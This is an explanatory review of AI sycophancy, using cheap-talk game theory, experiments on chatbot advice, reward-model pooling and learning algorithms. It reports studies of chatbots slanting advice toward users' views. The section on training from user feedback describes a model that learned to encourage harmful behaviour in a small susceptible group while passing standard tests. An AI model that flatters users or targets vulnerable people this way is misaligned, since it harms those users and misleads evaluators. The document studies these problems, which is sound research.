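This example no longer has intervals because messages now directly affect the credulous users' actions. Each extra bit of exaggeration leaves the advisor worse off, so it still sends higher reports for higher states. The argument also depends on an unlimited scale. On a scale that stops at 1, an advisor who wants to add 0.2 cannot add the full amount above 0.8, so some high states have to share a message.

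### How people respond to sycophantic advice

People who discount a sycophantic advisor correctly should still learn from it, while people who take its support at face value may become more extreme. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran the broadest test so far of which happens. They recruited about 1,500 American adults in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, including dividing money between savings and an investment fund, sharing money with a stranger, and estimating a tax bill.

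Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either without help or after talking for up to four minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The baseline chatbot imitated the style of consumer products. A more sycophantic version had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

Conlon and Schwardmann measured the effect on the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chatbot, this gap was about 1.03 standard deviations.

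| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of raising an argument if it supports the user's leaning (percentage points) | 29 | 59 |
| Share of its arguments that support the user's leaning (%) | 62 | 77 |
| Change in choices of people leaning up (standard deviations) | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change in choices of people leaning down (standard deviations) | +0.10 | +0.02 |
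| Change in the gap (standard deviations) | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The baseline chatbot favoured the user's side and still brought opposed users closer together, closing about a fifth of the gap. The estimated effect was convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and only one task, on how much to pay for coffee, showed even marginally statistically significant divergence. On questions with a correct answer, the conversations improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot produced significantly less convergence than the baseline, but it didn't push users apart. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 per cent expected a sycophantic chatbot to widen the gap.

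To see whether the baseline chatbot was typical, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and versions of GPT-5.6. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all 102 were less sycophantic than the other version. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant upward trend in sycophancy since 2024.

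Users did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot either. They rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this last difference was only marginally significant. These effects are small, and because the study compared a high level of sycophancy with an even higher one, they do not show that users would prefer a chatbot with none.

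Conlon and Schwardmann explain the convergence with a model of two users whose prior estimates, $\mu_{\text{up}}$ and $\mu_{\text{down}}$, lie on opposite sides of zero. The AI has a noisy signal of the truth. Its utility falls when it misreports the signal and rises when its message is on the user's side, so it shifts its message by $\beta$ towards the user's leaning. Because misreporting lowers the AI's utility, this isn't cheap talk in the strict sense, and no intervals arise.

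Each user subtracts the expected slant $\hat\beta$ and gives the result a weight $w$, with the remaining weight on their own prior estimate. Advice then changes the gap between the two users' choices by

$$w\big[2(\beta-\hat\beta)-(\mu_{\text{up}}-\mu_{\text{down}})\big].$$

The slant appears twice because it pushes the two users in opposite directions. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the prior gap is 1. If the slant is 0.3 and both users expect it, the gap shrinks by 0.5, as it would with an unslanted advisor. If the slant is 0.6, the gap shrinks by only 0.2 when users expect 0.3, and widens by 0.1 when they expect none. A change like OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 would therefore do most of its harm before users noticed that the model had become more flattering.

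Users in this model know how much the slant varies, and that variation lowers $w$. If the prior estimate and the AI's signal each have a variance of 1, $w$ is one half when the slant is perfectly predictable and one third when the slant also has a variance of 1. Unpredictable sycophancy thus makes advice less useful even to people who judge its average correctly, as in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model.

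The experiment fits this account but doesn't establish that users correct for sycophancy. The same formula predicts convergence among users who expect no slant, as long as the slant is less than half the prior gap. With a slant of 0.3, these users move 0.2 closer together. Sycophantic advice also contains real information, and 38 per cent of the arguments in the baseline conversations went against the user.

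Both explanations fit the two average effects in the table. If users expected exactly the baseline slant, a weight of 0.21 on the advice reproduces the change of −0.22, and reproducing the change of −0.03 requires the more sycophantic chatbot's slant to be 0.44 standard deviations greater than the baseline. If users expected no slant, and the slant was proportional to the chatbot's extra chance of raising a supporting argument, a weight of 0.38 and a baseline slant of 0.23 reproduce both changes.

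Better evidence that users allow for a chatbot's slant is that people who used AI tools at least weekly converged more than others, as they might if they had learned to expect sycophancy. However, frequent users also rated the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight. Conlon and Schwardmann did not measure how much slant participants expected. Telling some participants about the chatbot's measured slant before they talked to it would help to separate the two explanations. Participants who already allowed for the slant would respond as they would have without being told, and those who had expected none would converge more.

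The result may also not extend to every kind of advice. Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy could have stronger effects when people's identities are involved. They cite a study in which a chatbot instructed to be sycophantic made people less willing to repair a personal conflict than one instructed to be the opposite. A user in such a dispute may have no independent way to learn how slanted the advice is, since the chatbot has only the user's account.

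## One advisor model serving many users

Two people in a dispute may each describe it to the same chatbot. A bias is always relative to one receiver, so the chatbot then has two biases, one relative to each person. How much either person can learn from the chatbot depends on whether it must tell them both the same thing.

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) studies the simplest case, with two states and two receivers who each choose between two actions. In one example, a firm's statements about its profits reach both a bond-rating agency and a trade union. The firm always wants a high rating and low wage demands, so neither audience would believe its statements if it made them privately.

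An example with invented numbers shows how the agency and the union can both believe what the firm says in public. Suppose a high rating is worth 3 to the firm when it is profitable and 1 when it is not, while low wage demands are worth 2 in either case. A profitable firm that tells the truth gets the high rating, worth 3, and gives up low wage demands, worth 2. An unprofitable firm that tells the truth gives up the high rating, worth 1, and gets low wage demands, worth 2. The firm does better by telling the truth in both states, which Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. This requires the stakes to differ between states. If a high rating were always worth 3, the unprofitable firm would lie.

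In general, let $v_i$ be what the sender gains from the first receiver by telling the truth in state $i$ instead of lying, and let $w_i$ be what it gains from the second. The sender can be honest with the first receiver in private only if $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both at least zero. It can be honest in public as long as $v_1+w_1$ and $v_2+w_2$ are both at least zero. So a sender who would be honest with each receiver in private would also be honest in public, but the reverse doesn't hold.

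A second audience can also spoil communication that would work in private, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. For example, someone writing a recommendation letter may be less honest if the candidate will read it. Battaglini and Makarov tested such games in the laboratory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* and found clear evidence that adding an audience changes how the sender communicates.

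### Averaging the biases

Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, extend the uniform-quadratic game to two receivers. Suppose both users want the action $s$, while the advisor wants the first to choose $s+b_1$ and the second $s+b_2$. If both hear the same message, both choose the same action $a$, and the advisor's payoff is

$$-(a-s-b_1)^2-(a-s-b_2)^2=-2(a-s-\bar b)^2-\tfrac12(b_1-b_2)^2,$$

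where $\bar b$ is the average of the two biases. The last term doesn't depend on the action, so the advisor chooses its public message as if it faced one user and had the bias $\bar b$.

| Biases | What users learn in private | What users learn in public | Users' combined loss, private | Users' combined loss, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and −0.3 | Neither learns anything | Both learn the state | 0.167 | 0 |
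| 0 and 0.5 | Only the first learns the state | Neither learns anything | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 0 and 0.26 | Only the first learns the state | Both learn whether it is above 0.24 | 0.083 | 0.075 |

With biases of 0.3 and −0.3, each private conversation is babbling, because both biases exceed 0.25 in absolute value. In public the average bias is zero, so the advisor can reveal everything. If it overstated the state by 0.1, its loss on the first user would fall from 0.09 to 0.04, but its loss on the second would rise from 0.09 to 0.16. The second row shows subversion, since the advisor's strong bias with one user undermines its communication with the other, with whom it has no bias.

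If the advisor cares more about one user, a weighted average of the biases replaces the simple one, and the same algebra works for any number of users. Suppose the bias is 0.3 with 80 per cent of users and −0.3 with the rest. The average is 0.18, so all users can learn from a public message whether the state is above 0.14, although they would learn nothing from private messages.

Sycophancy produces opposed biases of this kind. The sycophant with a pull of 0.1 leaves a user whose opinion is 0 or 1 with a loss of 0.025. If it had to address both users at once, its average bias would equal its bias with a user whose opinion is 0.5, so each user's loss would fall to 0.0055.

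### Private conversations and shared weights

Goltsman and Pavlov point out that a public message to two receivers is equivalent to a message to one receiver whose bias could be either of the two. A deployed model is in the same position when it can't identify which kind of user has written to it. It has to choose the message that is best on average across the possible users, even though each conversation is private. The averaging result therefore depends more on the model's information about the reader than on who can read the message.

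Suppose the model's bias is 0.3 with half of users and −0.3 with the other half, and both the model and the user can see a profile that identifies the user's group correctly with probability $p$. The model's expected bias is then $0.3(2p-1)$ in one direction or the other. At $p=0.5$, it can reveal everything. At $p=0.75$, the bias is 0.15 and only two messages are possible. Above about $p=0.92$, the only equilibrium is babbling. Better information about the user makes this model less credible because the model can better tailor its lies to the user's group.

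Deployed models often have such information. Users state their opinions, memory features store facts about them, and a system prompt (the standing instructions from the business that runs the application) may describe the expected customer. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from each of 38 American students. They had models explain political topics with and without those conversations as context, and the students rated how far each explanation reflected their views. Adding the conversations raised the ratings by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, but only when the model could infer the student's views from them.

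In the same study, summary profiles of the user made three of the five models tested more agreeable when giving personal advice. The increase was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 45 per cent, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. So a model with information about its users can tailor its advice to them, but won't necessarily do so.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger test with invented users. They wrote 3,298 messages that each invited a model to endorse a doubtful claim, and measured how often 14 models agreed when they should have objected. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by an average of 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else changed the rate very little, so the effect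 depends on the information about the user.

A long earlier conversation also raised inappropriate agreement by about 2 points, even when it came from a different invented user. Tailoring explains this result less well. Personal conversation may therefore make models more agreeable in general, as well as giving them information about what a particular user wants to hear.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

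These experiments measure what models do with information about users after training. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show how training can teach a model to use such information against a few users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on feedback from simulated users. In each round, the model held conversations and another language model rated them as the user would. The next update used the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.

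In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about problems such as drinking, gambling or theft. Most gave high ratings for sound advice, but a minority gave them for encouraging the harmful behaviour. Users' background notes contained clues to which group they were in, such as a description of someone as easily convinced by the therapist. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else.

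Follow-up experiments, with equal numbers of the two kinds of user, showed that the model needed little information to tell them apart. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage the users who liked red. In another, the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out the difference during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

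A model might target such a small group because doing so can raise its average reward. Suppose susceptible users reward encouragement with 1 and caution with 0, and other users do the opposite. If 2 per cent of users are susceptible and the model can't identify them, caution gives an average reward of 0.98 and encouragement gives 0.02. But suppose 90 per cent of susceptible users and 1 per cent of the others have some visible trait. A user with the trait then has a 65 per cent chance of being susceptible, so the model raises its average reward by encouraging everyone who has it and cautioning everyone else. If 5 per cent of the other users had the trait, that chance would fall to 27 per cent, and caution would give the higher average reward whether or not a user had the trait. A small group is therefore safer when the signs that identify it are unreliable.

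The damage is hard to find by averaging over users. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Mixing in safety training didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the data.

The study used only simulated users and small models from 2024, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it does so in real products. Williams and colleagues also distinguish users from paid annotators. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. Anonymous feedback thus keeps the advisor closer to the public case, but it has a different problem when the annotators disagree.

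### Pooled feedback from raters who disagree

Raters disagree a lot. *PRISM*, a survey of 1,500 people from 75 countries summarised in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), found that preferences about AI responses were subjective and depended on context. A standard reward model still gives each response one score, learned from comparisons that don't record who made them. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call such missing information hidden context and work out what the score represents without it.

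With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, the reward model provably ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others, averaged over all voters. The score depends on how many people prefer a response, but not on how strongly they prefer it.

Their example is a college-admissions assistant that could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80 per cent of users have high incomes and lose 1 from reading about it, while the rest gain 10. Mentioning the grant is then worth 1.2 per user on average. But answers that mention it lose 80 per cent of comparisons with answers that don't, so their reward is 1.4 points lower and training makes the assistant mention the grant less.

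The Borda count can also produce a bias that no rater prefers. Suppose 55 per cent of raters like accurate estimates best and 45 per cent like estimates that are 0.3 too high, so the average favourite is 0.135 too high. Each rater always chooses whichever of two answers is closer to their favourite. The model being trained produces four kinds of answer.

| Answer is too high by | Average squared distance from raters' favourites | Win rate (%) | Win rate without the 0.45 answer (%) |
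|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.041 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 52 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 0.027 | 63 | 45 |
| 0.45 | 0.122 | 30 | n/a |

The reward model gives its highest score to answers that are 0.2 too high, which are neither group's favourite and are further from the average favourite than answers that are 0.1 too high. If the advisor stops producing the worst answer, which is 0.45 too high, accurate answers score highest instead, even though the raters' preferences haven't changed. The 0.2 answer had scored highest partly because everyone preferred it to the 0.45 answer, whereas the second group preferred even the 0.45 answer to an accurate one. The advisor's bias therefore depends on which alternatives the raters saw, as well as on what they want.

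Pooling isn't always this misleading. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by average utility if disagreement has the same distribution for every response and satisfies a mild further condition. But they prove that no method can always recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons, however many there are, because two populations with different average utilities can produce the same comparisons.

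*The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites a well-known argument for treating average utility as the target, Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that, under certain conditions of rationality and equal treatment, a social ranking must follow the sum of individual utilities. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures how far a trained policy falls short of the best achievable average, and describes the reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's choices. A bias calculated from that reward would be the advisor's bias on behalf of this fictional user.

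Siththaranjan and colleagues observed the effect of pooling in a real dataset, in which some raters were instructed to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful response in 52 per cent of cases, and one trained only on the harmlessness data in 4 per cent. A model trained on the pooled data preferred it in 25 per cent, a rate that neither set of instructions would have produced.

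The choice of raters can even reverse the preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the responses that people chose and rejected in three public datasets. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points. Annotators for Community Alignment, a dataset that samples people in five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The responses and the raters' roles also differed between datasets, so differences in the raters' values may explain only part of this gap.

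One remedy is to replace the pooled reward with separate ones. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reviews methods that learn a reward for each group of annotators, or estimate each person's reward from a few of their choices. In the admissions example, a personal reward would let the assistant mention the grant to the students who need it. But it would also give the policy the information that Williams and colleagues' model used to find susceptible users.

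*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) answers this worry by arguing that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also a form of manipulation, and that the risks of personalisation are manageable. The reply is fair for matters of taste. In the cheap talk game, learning what action a user would want in each state reduces the bias, but learning what the user believes about the state only makes it easier to slant the report. A personal reward learned from thumbs-up ratings mixes the two kinds of information, because people approve of answers that serve their goals and answers that confirm their beliefs.

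### Users who read the same message differently

Users may draw opposite conclusions even if an advisor sends them all the same messages. *Bayesian Doublespeak* (Cheng and Hsiaw, 2023) analyses receivers who are uncertain about both the state, such as whether a drug works, and the sender's motives. The sender gets a long series of signals about the state, each correct 75 per cent of the time. A good sender reports them truthfully, and a malevolent one reverses every signal.

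Suppose three quarters of the reports are favourable. Either the drug works and the sender is good, or it doesn't work and the sender is malevolent. If a user initially gives the drug a probability $\omega$ of working and the sender a probability $\lambda$ of being good, the final probability that it works is

$$\frac{\lambda\omega}{\lambda\omega+(1-\lambda)(1-\omega)}.$$

Two users who both start out 40 per cent confident in a claim can reach very different beliefs from the same reports. One who gives the sender an 80 per cent chance of being good rises to 73 per cent, while one who gives it a 20 per cent chance falls to 14 per cent. More reports can't bring them closer, because a good sender would send the same reports if the claim were true as a bad sender would if it were false.

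With an AI advisor, a more plausible worry is that its objective is simply to sell the drug. Such an advisor makes three quarters of its reports favourable whether or not the drug works. The trusting user then ends up 77 per cent confident that the drug works and the suspicious user 45 per cent, so only the first thinks it probably works, though neither has made an error of reasoning. The advisor's bias can be the same for both users, but its effect on their actions depends on what each already believed about the advisor.

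### An advisor that needs only some of its users

Private messages can also make a sender more credible. *Persuading part of an audience* (Salcedo, 2019) gives the example of a politician who needs just over half the votes. Each voter initially thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that she is competent, and will support her if that chance rises above 50 per cent. If she spoke publicly, she would always claim to be competent, so voters would learn nothing.

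In private she can tell every voter the truth if she is competent. If she isn't, she picks just over half of the voters at random, tells them that she is, and admits the truth to the rest. A voter who hears that she is competent knows that it may be a lie, but is about twice as likely to hear it if it is true. The probability that she is competent rises to

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.6\times0.5}=0.57,$$

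so everyone who hears the claim votes for her, and she wins whether or not she is competent.

The smaller the share she needs, the more convincing the claim becomes. Salcedo also considers a café that can serve only some of the tourists who pass by, with any overflow going to another branch. Suppose the café can serve a tenth of the tourists, who initially think its coffee has a 20 per cent chance of being good. If a chatbot always recommends the café when the coffee is good, but in only a tenth of conversations when it is bad, a recommended café has a 71 per cent chance of being good. The chatbot could do this with no contact between its conversations, by randomly sampling its answer in each one.

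Salcedo finds that the same approach works with quadratic payoffs like Crawford and Sobel's, where it allows some communication however biased the sender is. The threshold at a quarter therefore assumes that the sender cares about every receiver. The strategy fails if additional customers are worth anything to the café, because the café would then recommend itself to everyone. *Going Public* (2026) analyses a proposer who always sends each member of a group the most persuasive message available, and proves that private messages then achieve nothing that public ones can't. A developer that profits from every satisfied user is more like this proposer, while a business with limited stock is more like the café.

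### Whose ideal action counts

So far the sender has had one set of preferences, but an AI advisor usually acts for several parties, called its principals. A developer trains the model, a business deploys it with its own instructions, and a user asks it for advice. Each principal may want a different action in the same state.

Suppose the user's ideal action is $s$, a shop's is $s+0.12$, and the developer's is $s+0.03$, because the developer earns more when people buy but also wants them to come back. If the model gives the three equal weight, it aims for $s+0.05$. Its bias is then 0.05 relative to the user, −0.07 relative to the shop and 0.02 relative to the developer. A consumer group would correctly find that the model oversells, and the shop would correctly find that it undersells. If the shop used stronger instructions to eliminate the bias it had measured, the bias relative to the user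 would rise to 0.12, and the model could credibly send only two messages instead of three.

Developers may also introduce a bias unintentionally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that they thought likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model against each set of instructions, and against a second set that favoured the opposite value. For all 20 values, emphasising the value led to more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, by 3 percentage points on average. A developer who asks for supportive answers could therefore get an advisor that is biased relative to the developer's own aims as well as the user's.

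The user's ideal action can be ambiguous too. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, a gambler gives a thumbs-up when the chatbot encourages another bet. The chatbot has no bias if the ideal action is the one the gambler rates highly, but it has a large bias if the ideal action is the one that protects the gambler's savings.

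## What is communicated while the advisor is still learning

Even an advisor with one user, one objective and a constant bias that both sides know must settle on which messages to send. The sender in the cheap talk model works out an equilibrium, whereas a trained system tries messages and repeats those that were rewarded. Two studies put such a learner into Crawford and Sobel's game with the bias $b$ held fixed, and reached different conclusions about whether it ends up at one of the game's equilibria.

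### Learning from rewards

In both studies the sender is a table with a row for each state and a column for each message. Each cell holds an estimate, $Q(s,m)$, of the payoff from sending message $m$ in state $s$. In each round, the sender observes a random state, sends a message, sees what the receiver does and gets the reward $r=-(a-s-b)^2$. It then moves the estimate it has just used a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards that reward:

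$$Q(s,m)\leftarrow Q(s,m)+\alpha\,[\,r-Q(s,m)\,].$$

Suppose $b=0.1$, the state is 0.4 and the sender's estimate for a message is −0.05. If the receiver responds with 0.5, the sender's ideal response, the reward is 0. With $\alpha=0.1$, the estimate rises to −0.045, and every other cell stays the same.

The sender chooses messages by the softmax rule,

$$P(m\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,m)/\tau}}{\sum_{m'}e^{Q(s,m')/\tau}},$$

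where the temperature $\tau$ controls how much it experiments. If one of two messages looks better by 0.05, the sender picks it 62 per cent of the time at $\tau=0.1$ and 99 per cent of the time at $\tau=0.01$. The temperature starts high and falls, so the sender experiments a lot at first and little later. The rule has the same form as the exact RLHF solution, with $\tau$ as the penalty weight and a starting policy that makes every message equally likely.

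### When both sides learn

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2023) gave the receiver its own table, with a row for each message and a column for each action. Their game has six states (0, 0.2, and so on up to 1), six messages and eleven actions. They ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 biases between 0 and 0.5. The temperature fell towards zero, and the two learners typically settled within a million rounds.

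With so few states, it is easy to work out what theory predicts. Suppose the sender uses one message for a group of $n_1$ neighbouring states and another for the $n_2$ states just above them. In the top state of the lower group, it has no reason to send the higher message if

$$b\le 0.1+0.05\,(n_2-n_1).$$

When the bias is larger, the groups must therefore grow faster, just as each interval in the original game is $4b$ longer than the one before it. The table gives the most informative equilibrium at each bias. Its third column shows mutual information as the percentage of the initial uncertainty (entropy) about the state that the message removes.

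| Bias | Group sizes, from the lowest states up | Uncertainty removed (%) | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Every state separate | 100 | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 1, 2, 3 | 56 | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 2, 4 | 36 | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 1, 5 | 25 | 0.067 |
| Above 0.3 | 6 (babbling) | 0 | 0.117 |

Nearly all the simulations ended at or very close to an equilibrium. Even at the biases with the worst fit, the average gain from switching to a best response was only about 0.00085. Communication became less informative as the bias rose. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reached the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one.

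The learners fell further short of the theoretical maximum when the bias was small. Honest reporting is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1, but they reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. Once the bias reached about 0.05, they had dropped to the equilibrium that is the best available for biases just above 0.1.

Condorelli and Furlan suggest that such drops occur when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between two equilibria. Averaged over all states, however, the sender's advantage from the more informative equilibrium doesn't shrink as $b$ grows, because its loss is always the receiver's plus $b^2$. The near-indifference must therefore arise in particular states. If the receiver takes reports at face value, a sender in state 0 loses $b^2$ by telling the truth and $(0.2-b)^2$ by claiming 0.2, so telling the truth is better by $0.04-0.4b$. A sender choosing between only these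 two messages at a temperature of 0.02 would lie 12 per cent of the time with no bias, 27 per cent at $b=0.05$ and 40 per cent at $b=0.08$. A receiver that learns from such reports will respond to the two messages more similarly, which weakens the sender's reason to be honest. Honest reporting may therefore never become established, even when it would last if it did.

The main results held with three or nine states, with spare messages and with other loss functions. Slower cooling, which gives the learners more time to experiment, brought them closer to the best equilibrium. But when low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the sender, and the sender did better than under babbling. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for this.

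They also argue that their learners resemble people, who they say communicate slightly less in experiments than the best equilibrium allows. This is doubtful, because the study they cite most prominently, Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, reports that people communicate more than that.

### A receiver who always knows the current language

In the model of Calvano and colleagues, only the sender learns. The receiver knows the sender's current rule and responds to each message with the average state in which the sender sends it. Their example is a platform like Airbnb that suggests prices to hosts. Hosts can learn what the suggestions mean faster than the algorithm changes, but there are too many hosts for any one of them to influence the algorithm's training. Even after the temperature reaches its minimum in the simulations, the sender still experiments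 by picking a message at random once in a thousand rounds.

If the sender has no bias, babbling can't last. Suppose there are 21 states and 21 messages, the sender uses every message equally often in every state, and the receiver always chooses 0.5. By chance, the sender's estimate for one message in state 0.9 rises, and the sender now uses that message there 10 per cent of the time instead of 5. The receiver's response to the message moves from 0.50 to 0.52. The sender's loss from using the message then falls from 0.160 to 0.144 in state 0.9 and rises from 0.160 to 0.176 in state 0.1. The sender therefore uses it more in state 0.9 and less in state 0.1, and the message gradually comes to mean "high".

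Calvano and colleagues prove which equilibria an unbiased sender can learn when it experiments very little. Each message must cover consecutive states, the middle state must have its own message, and neighbouring groups must differ in size by at most one state. On a grid of 21 states, the least informative language that meets these conditions has groups of 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The receiver's loss is then 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, so even the worst outcome of learning achieves 98 per cent of the possible gain. This guaranteed share approaches 100 per cent as the grid becomes finer.

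Their simulations matched this bound. Senders that started from babbling ended with 98.0 to 99.5 per cent of the gain, and those that started from full revelation ended with 98.5 to 99.7 per cent. None of these runs ended with full revelation, although it was the best outcome for both sides and half of the runs started there.

The sender's own experiments add noise to its messages, which can give it a reason to misreport. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies a channel that sometimes replaces the sender's message with a random one. The receiver can't tell when this has happened, so it shifts its action towards 0.5. If a share $\varepsilon$ of messages is random and the rest are honest, a report of $x$ leads to the action $(1-\varepsilon)x+\varepsilon/2$. When the state is 0.05, an honest report therefore leads to an action that is slightly too high, and the sender can compensate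 by reporting 0. On the 21-point grid, reporting 0 brings the action closer to the one the sender wants if more than one message in 19 is random.

The final rate of one in a thousand is far below that threshold, but early in training, when the temperature is high, the sender chooses almost at random. It therefore learns to exaggerate, and it may get stuck with the groups of states it forms at that stage. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the temperature very slowly, the sender nearly always escaped and reached full revelation. Blume and colleagues show that having many more messages than states also helps, because the sender can use a few messages deliberately and the receiver can then be almost sure that one of these isn't an error.

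### A language that keeps changing

Introducing a bias changes the result completely. Calvano and colleagues prove that if there are $K$ states and

$$b>\frac{1}{2(K-1)},$$

the learner cannot settle at any of the game's equilibria. The threshold is half the distance between neighbouring states, which is 0.025 on the 21-point grid. Above it, every equilibrium puts several states into one group, so the sender needs fewer messages than it has. It sends the spare ones only by experiment, equally often in every state, and the receiver responds to them with 0.5. That is exactly what a sender in state $0.5-b$ wants, so it starts to use a spare message on purpose. In some equilibria the sender avoids having spare messages by using several interchangeable ones for the same group, but these are unstable too, because learning magnifies any small difference between the messages.

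In a simplified example, the bias is 0.1, the state is any number between 0 and 1, and the sender has three messages, A, B and C. At the start, the sender uses A and C as in the two-message equilibrium, and the receiver responds with 0.15 and 0.65. The sender doesn't use B, so the receiver's response to it is set at 0.5. In each round, the sender picks the best message for each state given the receiver's latest responses, and the receiver then works out what the messages now mean.

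| Round | States where the sender uses A | States where it uses B | States where it uses C | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 0.30 | None | 0.30 to 1 | 0.0308 |
| 1 | 0 to 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.48 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.0143 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.13 | 0.13 to 0.44 | 0.44 to 1 | 0.0171 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.40 | 0.40 to 1 | 0.0206 |
| 4 | 0 to 0.04 | 0.04 to 0.37 | 0.37 to 1 | 0.0237 |
| 5 | 0 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.35 | 0.35 to 1 | 0.0264 |
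| 6 | None | 0 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.0284 |
| 7 | 0.23 to 0.48 | 0 to 0.23 | 0.48 to 1 | 0.0140 |

In the first round, the sender starts using message B in the states where 0.5 is close to its ideal action. Those states average 0.35, so the receiver lowers its response to B from 0.5 to 0.35. The sender, which would like to exaggerate, then starts using B in slightly lower states too, and uses message A in fewer states. By round 6 the sender no longer uses A deliberately, so the receiver's response to A returns to 0.5. In round 7 the sender starts using A in the middle states, and the cycle repeats.

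Calvano and colleagues simulated biases of 0.1 and 0.2 on the 21-point grid, and every run ended in a cycle of this kind, which they call an "escalator". The sender groups the highest states under one or more stable messages. Below them, its messages at any moment almost fully reveal the state, but in each state it is learning to use the message of a higher state. The sender eventually stops using the lowest message, then reuses it for states near the middle.

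On average, both players did better in these cycles than in the best equilibrium, and the simplified example suggests why. The receiver's loss is below the equilibrium value of 0.0308 in every round after the start and averages 0.0218 over a full cycle. The sender's loss is always 0.01 higher than the receiver's, so the sender gains by the same amount. In equilibrium the sender has already taken every opportunity to exaggerate. While still learning, the sender keeps taking such opportunities, but the receiver understands each change before the sender makes the next one.

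A tester who recorded the messages in this example would find that A first meant "below 0.30", later "below 0.01" and then "between 0.23 and 0.48". The tester might conclude that the advisor's objective was drifting, although $b$ was 0.1 throughout. A change in an advisor's language therefore does not prove that its bias has changed.

### Can random messages explain the gain?

Random messages can improve communication even in equilibrium, so they might seem to explain why the cycling sender does so well. Blume and colleagues give an example with the same bias of 0.1, in which the channel replaces one message in 126 with a random one. The sender divides the states at 0.04 and 0.32 and uses almost all the available messages for the lowest interval, so nearly every error looks like a report of a very low state. Because such a report might be an error, the receiver responds with 0.1 instead of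 0.02. This is closer to what the sender wants in a low state, so the sender has less reason to exaggerate, and a third interval becomes possible.

The finer division reduces the receiver's loss by 0.0028. The messages lost to errors add back 0.0004 and the receiver's hedging another 0.0015, so the loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. This is also the limit. With the best level of noise, the loss is

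$$\frac{b(1-b)}{3},$$

and Blume and colleagues cite a proof that no equilibrium can do better even if the sender reports to an impartial mediator, who then makes a recommendation to the receiver. At $b=0.1$ the limit is 0.0300, well above the cycle's average of 0.0218. In the simplified example, then, most of the gain comes from the constant movement. Noise matters more when the bias is large. For any bias between a quarter and a half, where ordinary cheap talk is only babbling, any amount of noise makes some communication possible.

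### Why one language settles and the other does not

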